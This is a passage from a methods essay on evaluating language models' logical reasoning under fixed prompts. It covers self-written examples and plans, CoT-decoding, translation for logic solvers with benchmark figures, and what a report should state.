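PromptEval assumes that rewording the prompt doesn't change how hard each question is relative to the others. The Wharton results cast doubt on this, since adding "Please" made GPT-4o answer one question correctly far more often and another far less often. PromptEval's errors may partly cancel in an average, but it is a poor guide to any single question. It also needs known answers to score the replies, and using those scores to pick the best wording would be a prompt search.

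In the team's own test of 15 open models, scores with the best and worst of 100 templates typically differed by about 10 points within one MMLU subject, partly by chance. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the differences were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. Using several wordings is therefore most useful for small tests and close comparisons.

### Prompts that the model writes for itself

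Few-shot prompts need solved examples, which may not exist for a new kind of problem. Yasunaga and colleagues propose analogical prompting, in which the model writes its own examples. The prompt contains the problem and instructions to recall three relevant and distinct problems, explain their solutions, and then solve the original. The model does all of this in one reply.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, the method scored 41.6 percent on ordering five objects, compared with 35.2 for the generic instruction and 36.4 for three examples written by people. On judging arguments, it scored 58.8 percent, compared with 55.6 for both alternatives. It didn't help weak models, which couldn't write useful examples.

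The model's examples can be wrong. When Yasunaga and colleagues read 50 mathematics problems that the model had failed, they found irrelevant examples in 10 and relevant examples with wrong solutions in 12. The model failed the other 28 despite sound examples. In a logic puzzle, a faulty example might lead the model to assume that the first speaker is honest.

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, questioned whether the examples need to be relevant. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write examples about biology before solving mathematics problems. On GSM8K, it scored 75.3 percent with biology examples and 71.5 percent with relevant ones. Relevant examples did better on average over five BIG-Bench tasks, 63.2 percent to 61.7 percent, but the two kinds gave almost the same score on judging arguments.

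This seems to be partly because relevant problems are harder to solve. On MATH, 62 percent of the relevant examples had correct solutions, compared with 86 percent of random mathematics examples. When Qin and colleagues replaced the answers in the relevant examples with answers from GPT-4, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 44.4 percent. They also suggest having the model write a few problems once, checking them by hand, and using them for every question. This makes sense for logic puzzles, which a program can check. The checked examples then count as known answers, but nobody has used them to compare prompts.

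*Self-Discover* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024) has the model write a plan instead of examples. The model is given a few questions from the task, without answers, and 39 general hints such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?" In three calls, it selects some of the hints, adapts them to the task, and turns them into a form with blank fields. It then fills in that form for each question, using one call per question. The table gives accuracy in percent on the tasks closest to logic.

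| Task | Model | Direct answer | Generic instruction | Self-written plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging arguments | GPT-4 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Judging arguments | PaLM 2-L | 60 | 63 | 69 |
| Ordering seven objects | GPT-4 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Ordering seven objects | PaLM 2-L | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| Web of Lies | GPT-4 | 15 | 80 | 71 |
| Web of Lies | PaLM 2-L | 54 | 42 | 67 |
| Seven shuffled objects | GPT-4 | 24 | 80 | 68 |
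| Seven shuffled objects | PaLM 2-L | 22 | 58 | 36 |

GPT-4's 15 percent on Web of Lies is far below what guessing would score on a yes-or-no question, so it probably reflects a problem with the format of the answers. The other two columns are more informative. The plan did better than the generic instruction on judging arguments and worse on shuffled objects with both models, perhaps because a fixed form leaves less room to record every swap. Without known answers, an experimenter can't tell in advance which of the two will do better on a new task.

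Zhou and colleagues also compared the plans with prompts from an optimizer that had used a fifth of the data. The plans did better on three of four tasks. But the optimizer had tuned its prompts for PaLM 2-L, while the comparison used GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence that a self-written plan can replace tuning.

A preregistered study can use prompts that the model writes itself if the plan specifies the procedure for producing them. The experimenter should save every prompt, since another run may produce a different one. The instructions for writing the prompts may also reflect earlier tuning. Yasunaga and colleagues, for instance, chose three to five examples after comparing scores on GSM8K and MATH.

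### Changing how the software picks the answer

A benchmark may prescribe every word of the prompt and still leave open how the software picks tokens. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, use this freedom to find reasoning that the model would not normally write. Their method, CoT-decoding, has three steps:

1. Take the ten most probable first tokens of the reply, instead of only the most probable one.
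2. Continue from each of them with greedy decoding, which gives ten replies.
3. Choose between the replies by how confident the model is in the tokens of the final answer.

On a knights-and-knaves puzzle, the most probable reply might begin "C is a", which leads straight to a guess. A less probable first token might be "Suppose", which leads into a chain of thought. The measure of confidence is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(p_t^{(1)}-p_t^{(2)}\right),$$

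where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at position $t$. When PaLM 2-L had to say whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, its most probable reply was "odd", with a confidence of 0.117. Another reply first gave the year, 1964, and then answered "even" with a confidence of 0.949. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88 percent of the most confident replies contained a chain of thought.

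The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent. The CoT-decoding results are from a version that adds up the confidence behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Vote over ten sampled replies | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| CoT-decoding | 25.3 | 64.1 |
| Generic instruction, greedy decoding | 17.5 | 75.1 |
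| Generic instruction, vote over ten | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| Generic instruction, CoT-decoding | 48.4 | 87.0 |

For PaLM 2-L, the generic instruction alone beat CoT-decoding alone with about a tenth of the computation, so it is worth trying first when adding a sentence to the prompt is allowed. Without the instruction, an ordinary vote among sampled replies helped little because nearly all of them began with a direct answer.

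CoT-decoding helped less on longer logic problems. On Web of Lies, it raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 76 to 87 percent with three statements, but only from 53.6 to 57.6 percent with five. Wang and Zhou found that the model could write out the steps but failed to track who was telling the truth. They mostly tested models without instruction training. A current model that usually reasons before answering has less to gain, because its most probable reply already contains a chain of reasoning.

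The method needs more access to the model than most experiments do. The experimenter has to see the ten most probable first tokens, make the model continue from each one, and read the top two probabilities at every token of the answer. This is possible with an open-weight model, but a commercial service may not allow it. The number of first tokens is another setting to fix in advance.

Even when the chosen reply contains a chain of thought, the model may have ignored it and answered from the question alone, as *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) points out. High confidence does not rule this out, since a model can be confident in a conclusion just because it is believable.

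### Translating the problem for a logic solver

The largest change is to give the deduction to another program. The language model translates the premises into formulas, and a solver works out what follows. For the full knights-and-knaves puzzle, the solver gets the same three equivalences as before:

$$A \Leftrightarrow \neg B, \qquad B \Leftrightarrow (A \Leftrightarrow C), \qquad C \Leftrightarrow B.$$

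It finds the only assignment that satisfies them all, in which A is a knight and B and C are knaves.

A solver can also test a particular conclusion by checking whether it, and then its denial, can be true along with the premises.

| Premises with the conclusion | Premises with its denial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Impossible | The conclusion follows |
| Impossible | Possible | The conclusion contradicts the premises |
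| Possible | Possible | Cannot be determined |
| Impossible | Impossible | The premises contradict each other |

The last row of the table catches the contradictions that models often miss when they reason in words.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind with four solvers for different types of problem. If a solver can't parse the formulas, the language model gets the error message and tries again. Across five logic datasets, the system scored on average 39.2 percent higher than ordinary prompting and 18.4 percent higher than chain-of-thought prompting. *LINC* (2023), a similar system built around a theorem prover, improved accuracy in nearly every setting tested. Its mistakes were also very different in kind from those of chain-of-thought prompting, so disagreement between the two methods could be a useful warning of an error.

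The solver removes errors of inference but not errors of translation. Suppose the model translates B's statement, "A and C are of the same kind", as "A and C are both knights":

$$B \Leftrightarrow (A \land C).$$

In the full puzzle, the solver still finds that A is a knight and that B and C are knaves, so the answer doesn't reveal the mistake. In the shorter puzzle, which lacks the third formula, the same mistake leaves only one possible assignment, and the solver reports that A must be a knight. That conclusion follows from the formulas but not from the original premises. The solver gives no error message in either case, so asking the model to correct its errors wouldn't help.

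If nobody may test alternatives, the translation prompt is untuned too. Pan and colleagues' prompts explain the grammar of each formal language and include example translations, and someone has to write all of this. When Ali and colleagues tried Logic-LM with four small open models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, the models solved only 4 to 9 percent, compared with 53 to 58 percent with a plain prompt. On Zebra puzzles, which ask who owns what from a list of clues, Logic-LM did better than the plain prompt with two of the models and worse with the other two. Small models probably write too many faulty formulas for a solver to be useful.

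More recent work trains the model to use a solver well. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to write solver programs for puzzles about whether a set of conditions can all hold. Its accuracy rose from 14.1 to 97.2 percent, compared with 93.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The starting figure is misleadingly low because, before training, fewer than a fifth of the model's replies contained an answer the scoring program could read. Similar training that didn't encourage the use of logic solvers reached 83.5 percent, which is a fairer baseline. On a varied set of other puzzles, the trained model scored 59.9 percent, up from 33.9 but behind Claude Sonnet 5's 72.5.

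The training rewarded correct translations as well as correct answers. For each puzzle, a solver checked whether the model's formula was equivalent to the true one. Without that reward, 91.2 percent of the answers were right, but only 80.6 percent of the formulas were. A wrong formula can easily give the right answer to a yes-or-no question, so testing a solver-based method only by its answers will overstate how well it translates.

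Ali and colleagues used a solver only during training, to reward steps that were valid and added something new. Their best model reached 93 percent on knights-and-knaves puzzles, compared with 77.1 percent when training on the same kind of prompt rewarded only the format and the final answer. Either kind of training changes the model, so neither helps an experimenter who must keep the original one.

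That experimenter can still borrow the check Sun and Meel used. A new problem may not come with a correct formula to compare against, but the model can translate the premises twice, in separate runs, and a solver can check whether the two translations are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one is wrong. Equivalent translations may still share a mistake, so a person should read some of the formulas.

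A test with a solver measures the model and the solver together. Their combined performance is what matters for a product, or for a new problem where the aim is a correct answer, but comparing it with the results of people who had only pencil and paper would be unfair.

### What to report

Readers can judge a result from a fixed prompt only if they know how the experiment arrived at it. A report should include:

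| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts | The full text, including system instructions, solved examples, translation prompts and anything the model wrote for itself |
| How they were chosen | Every wording considered, when the choice was made, and any known answers that influenced it |
| Model and settings | The version, reasoning setting, decoding method, token limit and tools |
| Number of runs | Runs per question and per wording, with unfinished and discarded runs |
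| Scoring rule | How a program or person finds the answer, and how the rule treats wrong formats and "cannot be determined" |

The scoring rule needs care because it can make one kind of improvement look like another. In *Derivation Prompting* (Sastre, Moncecchi and Rosá, 2026), Claude 3 Opus answered 135 student questions from university web pages by applying a fixed list of rules, such as combining two statements that share an element. The share of "acceptable" answers was 89.6 percent, compared with 77.8 percent for a standard method. But replies that gave no information also counted as acceptable, and those rose from 75 to 92. The method's real benefit was to reduce false or partly false answers from 30 to 14, while the number of fully or partly correct answers went from 30 to 29. On a logic test, a prompt that makes a model answer "cannot be determined" more often could produce the same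 pattern.

If a language model does the scoring, its prompt also belongs in the report. Maia Polo and colleagues gave a judge model 100 differently worded instructions for scoring the replies of four similar models. The ranking of the four changed with 36 percent of the wordings.

A report should also state what a failure does and doesn't establish. If a model fails a question in all of $n$ independent runs, its true success rate with that prompt could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as

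$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is 95 percent after one run, 14 percent after 20, and 3 percent after 100. The calculation applies only to the prompt used, so more runs can't show how the model would do with a different prompt.

| What happened | What it supports |
|---|---|
| One failure with one prompt | The model can fail this question with this prompt |
| Failure in many runs with one prompt | The model rarely succeeds with this prompt |
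| Failure with several wordings fixed in advance | One unlucky wording is not the explanation |
| A wrong answer from a working solver | The translation is wrong, though the model might still solve the problem in words |
| The same invalid step across several wordings, with a request for reasoning and enough tokens | The model probably can't make this inference reliably without other help |
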